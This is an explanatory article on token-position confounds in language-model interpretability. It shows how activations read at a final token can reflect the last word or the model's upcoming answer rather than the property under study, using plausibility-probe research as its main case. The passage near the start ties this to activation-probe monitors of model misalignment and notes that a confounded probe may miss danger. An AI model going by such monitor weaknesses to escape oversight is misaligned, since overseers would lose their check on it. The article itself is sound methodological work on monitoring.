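# Token-position confounds in activation comparisons: when the final token reflects the answer and not the property under study

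## Comparing a language model's activations at one token

A token-position confound is a source of error in research on how language models work internally. To learn how a model represents a property, such as whether a described event is plausible, researchers often record the model's activations (its internal numbers) at one token in each text and compare two sets of texts. If the two sets also end in different words or lead the model towards different answers, the comparison picks up those differences too, and researchers can easily mistake them for the property.

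Companies now rely on readings of this kind to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, classifiers that run on these internal numbers, as the first layer of internal monitoring. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such monitors have become more urgent because more of a model's reasoning now does not appear in its text. A monitor built on a confounded comparison might respond to wording and miss the danger.

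### Tokens, layers and activations

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens may be whole words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. Given the opening of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most such models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for the purpose. The sentence "Someone chilled a drink using ice." has seven tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. Some models would split "chilled" in two, but this does not affect anything below.

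The model converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a second step, the feedforward network, works on each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. The vector at one token and one layer is called an *activation*. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so it produces 84 activations, or about 64,500 numbers, for the seven-token sentence.

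After the last layer, the model turns the activation at each token into a prediction of the next token. At "using", it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, including "ice" and "fire". At the full stop, it computes how the next sentence might begin. An activation depends on the text so far and also affects what the model writes next, and both facts matter for the confound.

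These models use causal attention, which means each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Causal2Vec* (2025) describes this as keeping earlier tokens from any information about later ones. The restriction is there because the model is trained to predict the next word, which it could simply copy if it had access to later tokens. The first sentence shares its first five tokens with a second sentence, "Someone chilled a drink using fire." Barring rounding error, the model therefore computes the same activations at those five tokens in both sentences, at every layer. The activations first differ at the sixth token, which is "ice" in the first sentence and "fire" in the second.

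### Why researchers read the final token

A grid of 84 vectors is hard to compare with the grid for another sentence, because the two sentences may have different numbers of tokens. A simple classifier needs the same number of inputs for every text. That number must also be fairly small, because with a few hundred texts and tens of thousands of inputs, some combination of inputs will separate almost any two groups. So researchers usually pick one layer and reduce each text to one vector.

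The final token is the natural choice because, under causal attention, each token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "drink" cannot depend on "ice", and the activation at "Someone" cannot depend on anything else in the sentence. *WPN* (2024), a paper on making models forget selected material, draws the usual conclusion that only the last token contains the information of the entire sentence. *MEXA* (2024), which compares how models represent the same sentence in different languages, likewise describes the last token as a standard way to get a single vector for a sentence. In the experiments of *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026), the classifier still uses the last token, ignoring padding, for models with causal attention, but it uses the first token for encoder models, an older design in which attention runs both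 ways.

Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same assumption in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to train a tool that describes activations in English. They first cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the final token of each, and paired it with a summary of the text up to that token. They then trained one model to write the summary from the activation and another to rebuild the activation from the summary. After this first stage, the two models together typically recovered 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. This is decent evidence that a final activation holds something like the gist of a text, but more than half of the variance is left over and may reflect other information.

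Causal attention lets the final activation depend on every word, but that activation may retain little information about the early ones. *MEXA* warns that the influence of earlier tokens may have faded by the end, and *WPN* objects that reading one token discards the information in the others. Both use weighted averages over all tokens instead. If the influence of earlier tokens does fade, a reading at the final token reflects the closing words more than the earlier ones, and in the example the closing word is the one that changes.

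"The final token" can also refer to at least three positions, and the interpretation of a difference in activations depends on the position.

The last word is the final content token, here "ice" or "fire". The model's first layer receives a different vector for each word, so the activations at the last word would differ even if the model did not represent plausibility.

The full stop comes after the sixth token and is a *fixed token*, meaning that it is the same in every text, so its starting vector is identical in the two sentences. Any difference at the full stop in later layers must have come from the sixth token through attention, because the sentences differ only there. Researchers like the full stop partly for this reason and partly because earlier work found that models gather some information, such as the sentiment of a sentence, at punctuation marks.

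Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, which adds further tokens. In the prompt that Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) gave to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, the template follows the user's text with a marker that closes the message, a marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". These tokens are also fixed, but the model begins its reply right after them, and it computes the first token of that reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt. If the user has asked whether the event is plausible, that first token may well be "Yes" or "No".

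The same paper shows how much the choice of token position matters. Dimofte and colleagues had models reason through small mazes, and trained classifiers to predict from a single activation which of four moves the model would settle on. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. A linear classifier trained on sentence-ending punctuation scored 58 per cent on held-out tokens of that kind but 41 per cent on tokens picked at random, so part of what it had learned was specific to punctuation.

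### Tools for the comparison

The *target property* is the property a researcher hopes to find in the activations; in the example, it is plausibility. A *minimal pair* is two texts that are identical except for one controlled change. The two sentences about the drink are a minimal pair because they differ only in the sixth token. This design is meant to rule out topic, length and grammar as explanations for any difference between them.

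A *difference-in-means direction* is the mean activation of one condition minus the mean activation of the other. Write h(x) for the activation of text x at the chosen token and layer, and suppose there are n plausible texts p₁, …, pₙ and m implausible texts q₁, …, qₘ. Then the direction is

d = (1/n) · [h(p₁) + … + h(pₙ)] − (1/m) · [h(q₁) + … + h(qₘ)].

With minimal pairs, n equals m and d is the average of the differences within pairs. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the plausibility study behind the example, computed its directions this way at the full stop. To score a new text, one multiplies each number in its activation by the corresponding number in d and adds up the products. A higher score means the text is nearer the plausible side.

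A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. The difference in means gives each number in the vector a weight by subtracting two averages. A linear probe also has a weight for each number, but training sets the weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. Dimofte and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but does not show that the model uses it.

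Researchers often report how well a score separates two groups as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, ten plausible and ten implausible sentences can be matched into a hundred different pairs with one of each. If the plausible sentence scores higher in ninety of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.9.

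Two further methods change the activations instead of only measuring them. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations during a run to see how the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, replace an activation h by

h + α · ‖h‖ · d/‖d‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and α sets the strength. They did this at a single newline, after the first line of a rhyming couplet, and roughly half the time Claude Opus 4.6 gave up the rhyme it had been heading for, "rabbit", most often for "mouse" or "house".

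*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see whether the output changes. For example, one could run the model on the "ice" sentence, replace the activation at the full stop with the one from the "fire" sentence, and let the model continue. If it then continues as it would after the "fire" sentence, the copied activation held something the model uses, but the experiment alone doesn't show whether that was the implausibility of the event or the word "fire".

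### Two differences in one comparison

Suppose a researcher computes the direction for the two sentences at the full stop and finds a large difference. The sentences differ in whether the event they describe is plausible, but also in that one contains "ice" and the other "fire". The activations could differ because of those words even if the model didn't represent plausibility at all. The vector d contains both differences added together, and the researcher can't separate them using only these two sentences.

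Two more sentences would help distinguish the explanations. "Someone lit a candle using fire." is plausible, and "Someone lit a candle using ice." is not. The "fire" sentence should score higher than the "ice" sentence if d reflects plausibility, and lower if d mostly reflects the difference between ice and fire. The original pair alone does not favor either explanation.

Real studies average over many pairs, which reduces the problem. The example comes from the materials for *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which contain 70 openings, each with a set of alternative endings. For instance, a cake bakes inside an oven or a freezer, and a hammer or a leaf smashes a pumpkin. Averaging over all 70 should largely remove whatever is specific to "ice" or "oven", but it will not remove anything the plausible endings share besides plausibility. Ovens, hammers and ice are the things people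 usually mention after those verbs, so a model that only distinguished expected words from unexpected ones would also produce a consistent direction. Testing the direction on new pairs does not help if they follow the same plan.

Hu and colleagues put the decisive words at the end because they wanted to compare the probabilities that models assign to the phrases. Models predict from left to right, so when the phrases share an opening, any difference in probability has to come from the ending. The same layout is a problem when comparing activations, because it ties the property to the ending in every item.

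The confound can also come from the *answer*, the output that the model gives or is about to give, instead of the closing word. If we add the question "Is this plausible?" to each sentence and read the activation just before the reply, both texts end with the same words, but a model that judges correctly is about to write "Yes" after one and "No" after the other. A probe that detects the coming "Yes" will then give the same results as a probe that detects plausibility.

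Dimofte and colleagues faced this confound in their maze experiments. Their first label was the move the model gave when they cut its reasoning short and forced it to answer. They point out that good accuracy on this label could partly reflect what the model was about to say. So they added a label based on the maze itself, which recorded whether the goal was to the left or right of the model's position. Linear probes predicted this label with 88 per cent accuracy at the layer they had selected, against a chance level of 50 per cent. But a model whose goal is on the left tends to move left, and Dimofte and colleagues concede that even this label does not fully separate the goal from the plan.

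## How an answer or an ending reaches the final token

An ending or an upcoming answer can reach the final token through the identity of the last word, through attention from a fixed token back to the ending, or through the model's preparation of its reply. More than one of these routes can operate at once. The possible routes depend on which token is chosen, so a researcher can often work out beforehand what a comparison might pick up.

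### Texts that begin the same way

Any two texts, like the "ice" and "fire" sentences, have identical activations before the first token that differs. The activation at a token starts out depending only on the token and its position. Each layer then computes its activation at token t using only the previous layer's activations at tokens 1 to t. If two texts share their first k tokens, their activations at those tokens therefore match before the first layer and after every layer.

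Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, used this property to recover texts from activations. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activation observed there, then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

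Causal attention also limits what a minimal pair can show. If two texts differ only in their ending, their activations are identical at every token before the ending. The property under study can therefore make a difference only at tokens where the ending can make one too. Choosing another layer does not separate the two effects. Adding the same words after both endings doesn't either, because every later token can attend to the ending.

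Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for almost all parameter values, two different texts produce different activations at their final tokens. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same final-token activations in any model or layer they tested. A non-zero difference at the final token is therefore no evidence that a model represents plausibility, since any two different texts would show one. The researcher has to find out what the difference consists of.

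### The last word

Unless later layers cancel the last word's starting vector, it remains part of the activation there.

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, measured how large this effect can be in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The test sentences described an afternoon spent either reading a novel or watching a lecture, and called it extremely "boring" or extremely "dull". Tuomi subtracted the lecture activation from the novel activation at the last word and used the model's own output matrix to list the tokens that the difference favored. When both sentences ended in "dull", the list at layer 4 included "novels" and "literary" on one side and "seminar" on the other. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference at layer 1 was about ten times as long, and the list was filled with word endings such as "ers" and "ly". Tokens related to the novel and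 the lecture appeared only in layers 30 to 32, the last in the model.

"Boring" and "dull" mean nearly the same thing, so this was a mild mismatch compared with "ice" and "fire". But Tuomi chose the examples from several hundred readings because they were illustrative, so the factor of ten may not be typical.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) saw the same effect in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements. They plotted activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models, usually read at the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, with those ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. This mostly adds noise in their data, because "China" ends both true and false statements. If a word ended only true statements, clustering by that word could be mistaken for clustering by truth.

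### Punctuation and other fixed tokens

A fixed token receives information about the ending through attention, which assigns a weight to every token so far and adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. If nearly all the weight falls on the last word, the fixed token receives a transformed copy of that word's activation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found this at the newline after the first line of a rhyming couplet in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Three of the model's attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights, put between 95 and 99 per cent of their weight at the newline on the last word of the line.

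The idea that punctuation collects information from the words before it dates back to at least 2023, when Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models partly summarise sentiment there. They gave Pythia-2.8b stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and measured how strongly the model expected a character to feel "excited" or "nervous" about an invitation. They then used activation patching to replace information from the phrases about loving or hating parties with that from a story in which the feelings were reversed, leaving the commas after the phrases unchanged. This reduced the gap between the two predictions by 38 per cent. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent.

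The model relied more on punctuation when the phrases were farther back in the text. When the phrases ended in full stops and no irrelevant text followed them, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues also tested the model on real film reviews, using only those it classified correctly. Removing a sentiment direction from the activations at every token lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the information must have come from other words. It is less clear whether the commas in the stories hold a summary such as "this character dislikes parties" or just a trace of the word "hates".

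In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. In the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. The activations at a full stop may therefore contain more information about the preceding text than those at the last word, at least when that word is a noun.

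A more direct way to test whether models depend on punctuation is to erase the activations at punctuation tokens. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using three small models: GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first trained the models to answer true, false or unknown to logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round, given that Harry is tall and tall people are round. The models reached 93 to 96 per cent accuracy. Then, one layer at a time, the researchers set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or at all the other tokens. The punctuation at a layer is necessary if accuracy collapses in the first case, and sufficient if accuracy survives in the second.

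The models differed sharply. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but no layer met both conditions. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that some of the variation may be due to the length of text each model can process, or to Gemma having been trained on a larger model's outputs. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right, because the three models differ in size, architecture and training.

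When Chauhan and colleagues tested the question mark and the full stops separately in GPT-2, the question mark was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers, while the full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. The question mark ends the puzzle, where the model settles on an answer, so its importance in the late layers may have more to do with the answer than with stored sentence content.

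The full stops are better evidence of copying, and a further experiment supports this. Chauhan and colleagues took the activation at the full stop after a sentence such as "Ben is purple", inserted it at the first full stop of a different puzzle, and asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the inserted sentence rose from about 20 per cent to about 60 per cent at layer 4, then fell back. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was hardly any effect in Gemma. This swap is less disruptive than zeroing, which could lower accuracy simply because it gives later layers a vector that never occurs in normal use.

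The confound may still be present at Gemma's full stops, because these experiments measure what a model uses, whereas a comparison of activations picks up whatever is present, used or not. Results on what is present vary much less between models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to write out the preceding sentence from the activation at the full stop alone. They did this for seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, at five layers in each. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reproduced every word in the right order for every model and every layer tested, including the first. It was typically right more than 85 per cent of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than half the time for complex sentences, where a single wrong word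 counted as a failure.

That network was a six-layer transformer, so it could have used information that a simple direction would miss. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) instead used linear probes on the full stop in the last layer of three language models. The probes identified the subject, verb and object of sentences like "the actor will see the chef" with high accuracy. The object is the last word before the full stop, so a linear comparison there can pick up the closing word. Some experiments on truth have replaced the full stop with a colon, but attention can still copy from the same words.

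### The end of the prompt

At the end of a prompt, the activation has to favor the coming answer even when every text closes with the same tokens.

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two example statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". Using activation patching, they copied in activations one at a time from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each one moved the model towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt. They suspected that the last word and full stop are where the model stores whether the statement is true. When they applied the model's output step directly to the activations at the end of the prompt, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE", so a direction taken from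 those activations would reflect the answer, even if it also reflected other things. For most of their study, they dropped the examples and "This statement is:" and used the activations at the full stop.

Moving the reading by one token can change whether it reflects the kind of fact under discussion or the answer. Tuomi compared "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", Phi-2 predicts "is" in both texts, and the difference between the activations favored words about places on one side and words about money on the other. At "is", where the two texts lead to different continuations, the difference favored "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris" on one side and "yen" and "dollar" on the other.

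The activation can also reflect more of the coming output than its first token. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph of Llama-3.2-3B's output from its activations at a single token, the blank line between paragraphs. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the reconstructions scored 0.55 against the paragraph the model went on to write. Text generated without any context scored 0.20. Text generated from the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so the activations were about as useful for predicting the paragraph as those five tokens. If two sets of prompts lead to different kinds of replies, a comparison at the end of the prompt could pick up the topic or style of the reply as well as its first word.

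Copying from earlier text and preparing later text are hard to tell apart with a probe. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, a probe at the newline could predict the rhyme at the end of the second line, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. This could be planning, but they point out that the newline may just attend to the end of the first line. If that line ends in "fright", a copy of "fright" is enough for a probe to predict "night".

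To test this, they patched in the newline activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of its completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Probes had succeeded at the newline in all three models, so in two of them the information the probes found had almost no effect on the rhyme. Even in Gemma, the newline gets this information from heads that attend to the last word, so the copied ending and the planned answer are partly the same.

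### What a difference in means adds together

Suppose the activation at the chosen token is a sum of separate effects. Let P be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the model is about to give a certain answer, such as "Yes", and 0 if not. Then

h = c + P · b_P + A · b_A + e,

where c is a constant vector, b_P is the effect of the property, b_A is the effect of the answer, and e is everything else. The mean activation of the texts with the property is c + b_P + b_A · Pr(A = 1 | P = 1), plus the mean of e. For the texts without it, the mean is c + b_A · Pr(A = 1 | P = 0), plus the mean of e. If e has the same mean in both groups, subtracting gives

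d = b_P + b_A · [Pr(A = 1 | P = 1) − Pr(A = 1 | P = 0)].

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It also applies to endings if A records whether the text closes with a certain word. The term is zero if the answer is equally common in both groups, and a researcher can arrange this by choosing the texts. Collecting more texts of the same kind does not shrink it. If the answer is the model's verdict on the property, the bracket gets closer to 1 as the model gets better at the task, so the confound is worst in the models that judge the property best.

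An example with two-number activations shows that d can point almost entirely along the answer axis. Let b_P = (0.2, 0) and b_A = (0, 2), so the answer has ten times the effect of the property. Suppose the model is about to say "Yes" for 90 per cent of plausible sentences and 10 per cent of implausible ones. The bracket is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and d = (0.2, 0) + 0.8 · (0, 2) = (0.2, 1.6). The cosine between d and the answer axis is 1.6/√2.6, or about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine between d and the property axis is only about 0.12.

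With 100 sentences of each kind, and leaving out c and e, the scores are as follows.

| Sentence | Coming answer | Number | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | 90 | (0.2, 2) | 3.24 |
| Plausible | No | 10 | (0.2, 0) | 0.04 |
| Implausible | Yes | 10 | (0, 2) | 3.20 |
| Implausible | No | 90 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two middle rows show the discordant cases, where the model's answer does not match the property. Every implausible sentence that the model is about to call plausible scores far above every plausible sentence that it is about to call implausible. The AUROC on these 20 sentences is therefore 0, the worst possible value. On all 200 sentences it is 0.99, because the score misorders only 100 of the 10,000 pairs of one plausible and one implausible sentence. If random variation hid the small gaps of 0.04, the AUROC would still be about 0.90. A test on new sentences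 from the same source would look just as good.

This can happen even when the answer effect is much less than ten times as large. When the two effects are at right angles, as here, d misranks the discordant cases whenever the bracket times the squared length of b_A is greater than the squared length of b_P. With a bracket of 0.8, b_A only has to be 12 per cent longer than b_P. With the effects in the example, d would misrank these cases even if the answers were roughly balanced. If the model said "Yes" to 55 per cent of plausible sentences and 45 per cent of implausible ones, d would be (0.2, 0.2), and the discordant cases would score 0.04 and 0.40, still in the wrong order.

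Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately produced a similar distortion. They built steering directions for ten concepts by subtracting the average over all concepts from each concept's mean. They did this first with texts on a natural mix of topics, then with the same number of texts, about 90 per cent of them on one topic. With the skewed texts, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score, which combines how well the concept comes through with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The unwanted variable was topic, and they averaged activations over all tokens, so the experiment does not measure how large an answer's effect is at a final token. But it does show that an imbalance in the texts can cause a large error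 in the direction, and that removing the unwanted component can undo most of the damage.

Real comparisons often contain several imbalances. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrasting prompts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sets. Under the additive assumption, each of these features adds a term to d equal to its effect multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the sets.

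### What the sum leaves out

In the formula, the answer has the same effect whether or not the property is present. If the answer and the property interact, the activation has a further term, P · A · b_PA, and the difference in means gains b_PA · Pr(A = 1 | P = 1). This term remains even when the answer is equally common in both groups. In that case d is still meaningful as the average effect of the property across the answers in the data, but it could change with a different mix of answers.

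A plain sum also cannot represent how words relate to each other. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a sentence's activation were the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. They propose that models combine each word with its role in the sentence before adding the results, so that "dogs" contributes a different vector as subject than as object. The effect of "ice" at the start of a sentence may therefore differ from its effect at the end, so subtracting an estimate made from sentences that begin with the word may not correct for it in sentences that end with it.

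Zhang and McCoy predicted the activation at the full stop by adding one contribution each for the subject, the verb and the object. This sum explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in each of the three language models. Their sentences differed only in those three words, so whatever the sum missed must come from combinations of words or from imperfect fitting. Plausibility depends on combinations, since neither "chilled" nor "ice" is plausible by itself. A model's representation of plausibility at the full stop would therefore have to lie largely in the smaller part of the variance that the separate words do not explain.

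## Plausible and impossible events read at the full stop

Lepori and colleagues wanted to know whether language models represent the plausibility of an event or only assign lower probabilities to sentences about odd events. Those probabilities can be a poor guide to plausibility. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about unlikely events, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, with sentences about impossible ones, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. A model might still distinguish the two internally, and Lepori and colleagues looked for that distinction in the activations at the full stop. The directions they found could reflect how the sentence ends instead of the event it describes.

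### Computing the directions

The study sorts events into four categories, with these examples:

| Category | Meaning | Chilling a drink using… |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | snow |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any possible world | yesterday |

"Yesterday" is inconceivable because the phrase calls for a physical thing, and a day isn't one. Linguists call such a requirement a selectional restriction.

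The eleven models were the four sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion. The sentences came from the 70 openings in *Shades of Zero*. Lepori and colleagues computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of the six pairs of the four categories.

They chose the layer for each direction by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the sentence pairs into five parts, computed the direction from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. With 70 pairs, each test would use about 14. They kept the layer with the best accuracy, or the median layer if several tied, and recomputed the direction from all the pairs.

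To classify a new pair, they scored both sentences and compared the scores. Let d be the direction for probable minus impossible, h₊ the activation of the probable sentence and h₋ that of the impossible one. The classification is correct if h₊ · d > h₋ · d, so guessing would be right half the time. The same condition can be written as

(h₊ − h₋) · d > 0.

Anything the two activations share therefore cancels out, leaving only the effect of the closing words in most pairs. A direction that reflected some general feature of endings would also pass this test if the new endings differed in that feature.

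### Accuracy on other sentences

The tests used three other data sets. The set by Goulding and colleagues (2024) has sentences such as "Someone is about to clean a cloud". Its impossible events include biological ones, such as being born with two wings. The set by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues (2021) includes events that are inconceivable because an object does something only a living thing can do. The set by Kauf and colleagues (2023) has similar violations, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

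For comparison, Lepori and colleagues classified each pair by sentence probability, counting the more probable sentence as the more plausible. They also tried random directions and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They took the first three principal components at the final token of Wikipedia sentences and used cross-validation to find the one that best separated each pair of categories.

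The table lists the six comparisons in the order the distinctions appeared with larger models, more training and deeper layers.

| Comparison | Other data sets with both categories | Order of appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Probable and inconceivable | Vega-Mendoza, Kauf | First |
| Improbable and inconceivable | Vega-Mendoza, Kauf | First |
| Impossible and inconceivable | None | First |
| Probable and impossible | Goulding | Second |
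| Probable and improbable | Goulding, Vega-Mendoza, Kauf | Third |
| Improbable and impossible | Goulding | Fourth |

Five of the eleven models have at least 2 billion parameters. Averaged over those five, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on all five comparisons that the other data sets allow, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the principal components and the random directions. Lepori and colleagues give these accuracies only in a chart, but Brown University's news release about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), puts the accuracy in telling improbable events from impossible ones at roughly 85 per cent. This is a strong result because that distinction was the last to appear.

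The six smaller models did worse on every comparison. In these models, sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events more accurately than the direction did. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction covering both kinds of inconceivable event. The sentences used to compute the direction replace a physical thing with an abstract noun, as when someone bakes a cake inside a sigh, while the test sentences replace a living thing with an object. A direction that mostly separated concrete nouns from abstract ones would fail in the same way, so the confound may well explain the smaller models' results.

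### The endings in the original sentences

The closing words differ sharply between at least two of the categories. In *Making Sense of Nonsense*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman print 15 impossible and 15 inconceivable items from the same materials, and no ending appears in both lists. The impossible items end in physical things, such as a leaf, a thimble, milk or the sun. The inconceivable ones end in abstract or non-physical nouns, and eight of the 15 are things people do with their breath or voice: gasp, sigh, giggle, whisper, mumble, yawn, groan and sneeze. They chose these items partly because at least 75 per cent of participants agreed on the category, so the contrast may be sharper here than in the full set. A direction that only detected abstract or non-physical nouns would separate the two lists almost perfectly.

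Hu and colleagues considered keeping the ending constant and changing the opening when they wrote an earlier, 30-item version of the materials in 2024. They called this infeasible because some of their endings, such as "superpowers", could never be physically possible. "Yesterday" has the same problem, since it cannot chill, bake or smash anything. But "fire" and "a freezer" are impossible in one context and ordinary in another, so it should be possible to match endings across the probable, improbable and impossible categories, though not the inconceivable one.

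They were mainly worried about word frequency, which they checked using counts from Google Books. The endings were about equally frequent in the probable, improbable and physically impossible conditions, but more frequent in the inconceivable one. Rarity therefore can't explain why models assign the inconceivable endings low probability. But average surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A direction that reflected only the surprisal of the ending would therefore also put the four categories in the right order.

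### Sentence probability as a control

Sentence probability controls for this fairly well because, when the two sentences in a pair share an opening, comparing their probabilities is nearly the same as comparing how strongly the model expected each ending. A direction that was just a noisy copy of this expectation should not do better than the expectation itself, but the directions did on several comparisons. This is Lepori and colleagues' main argument that models represent plausibility separately from probability.

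The other two controls are much less informative about the ending. A random direction has no particular relation to plausibility or to closing words, so a direction made up only of ending features would also separate the categories better than a random one. Principal components capture what varies most across ordinary sentences, which may have little to do with the endings in these materials. Both controls show that an arbitrary direction is not enough to separate the categories, but neither shows what the successful directions contain.

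### Transfer and the adversarial pairs

Because the directions also work on the other data sets, they cannot depend only on particular words such as "ice" or "oven", or on words like "using" and "inside" that introduce the endings in the original sentences. They also work for biological impossibilities, although the impossible examples used to find them came from physics. But the new sentences often have unexpected endings for the same reason as the old ones. For example, cleaning a cloud is impossible, and "cloud" is also an unexpected word after "clean a".

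Two groups of pairs were harder because their authors had set familiar cues against the correct answer or removed them.

Kauf and colleagues' data include pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In the larger models, the directions distinguished these pairs reliably. This rules out any score that depends only on which words a sentence contains, including how frequent, abstract or closely related they are. The last word could still explain the result, because one sentence ends in "laptop" and the other in "teacher". Unexpectedness could too, since sentence probability also distinguished these pairs well.

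The pairs from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues set expectation against plausibility. In one, a traveler or a microscope funds scientific research. A microscope is related to research but can't fund it, while a traveler is unrelated but could. The explorer and brake examples come from the same materials. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on these pairs because related words become more probable even where they make no sense, but the directions were reliable. If the directions reflected only how unexpected the last word was, they should have failed too. They should also have failed if they reflected only unexpectedness adjusted for how common the word is, because the research context presumably makes "microscope" more likely than usual.

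But one of the principal components, computed from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, also did well on these pairs. The study used plausibility labels only to pick the component. This suggests that something simpler than plausibility can solve the task. In the examples that Michaelov and colleagues give, a cure is discovered by a person in the possible sentences (a doctor, a patient or a guest) and by a thing in the impossible ones (medication or a stamp), so a direction that only separated people from things would get every such pair right.

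The same direction would get the reordered pairs wrong, because the plausible sentence there ends in a thing, the laptop, and the implausible one in a person, the teacher. This fits the results for the principal components, which did well on only one group of pairs, though Lepori and colleagues did not examine what the components represented. Their own directions succeeded on both groups, so they are unlikely to depend only on whether the last word is a person. The test is slightly weaker because it used a different direction for each group, probable minus inconceivable for the reordered pairs and improbable minus inconceivable for the others. But both directions were computed with the same inconceivable endings, so it would be odd if one gave higher scores to people and the other to things.

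A direction that mixes unexpectedness with a distinction between types of noun is harder to rule out. Unexpectedness might be enough to separate the reordered pairs, and the noun distinction might be enough for the microscope. The direction could then succeed on both without representing plausibility itself.

Passive sentences would have been a useful addition because they would keep the last word constant, although the grammar would then differ. The plausible sentence "The laptop was bought by the teacher" ends in the same two words as the implausible "The laptop bought the teacher". Kauf and colleagues used both active and passive sentences and found that models' scores generalised well between them. Lepori and colleagues report no such comparison for the directions.

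### Human judgments

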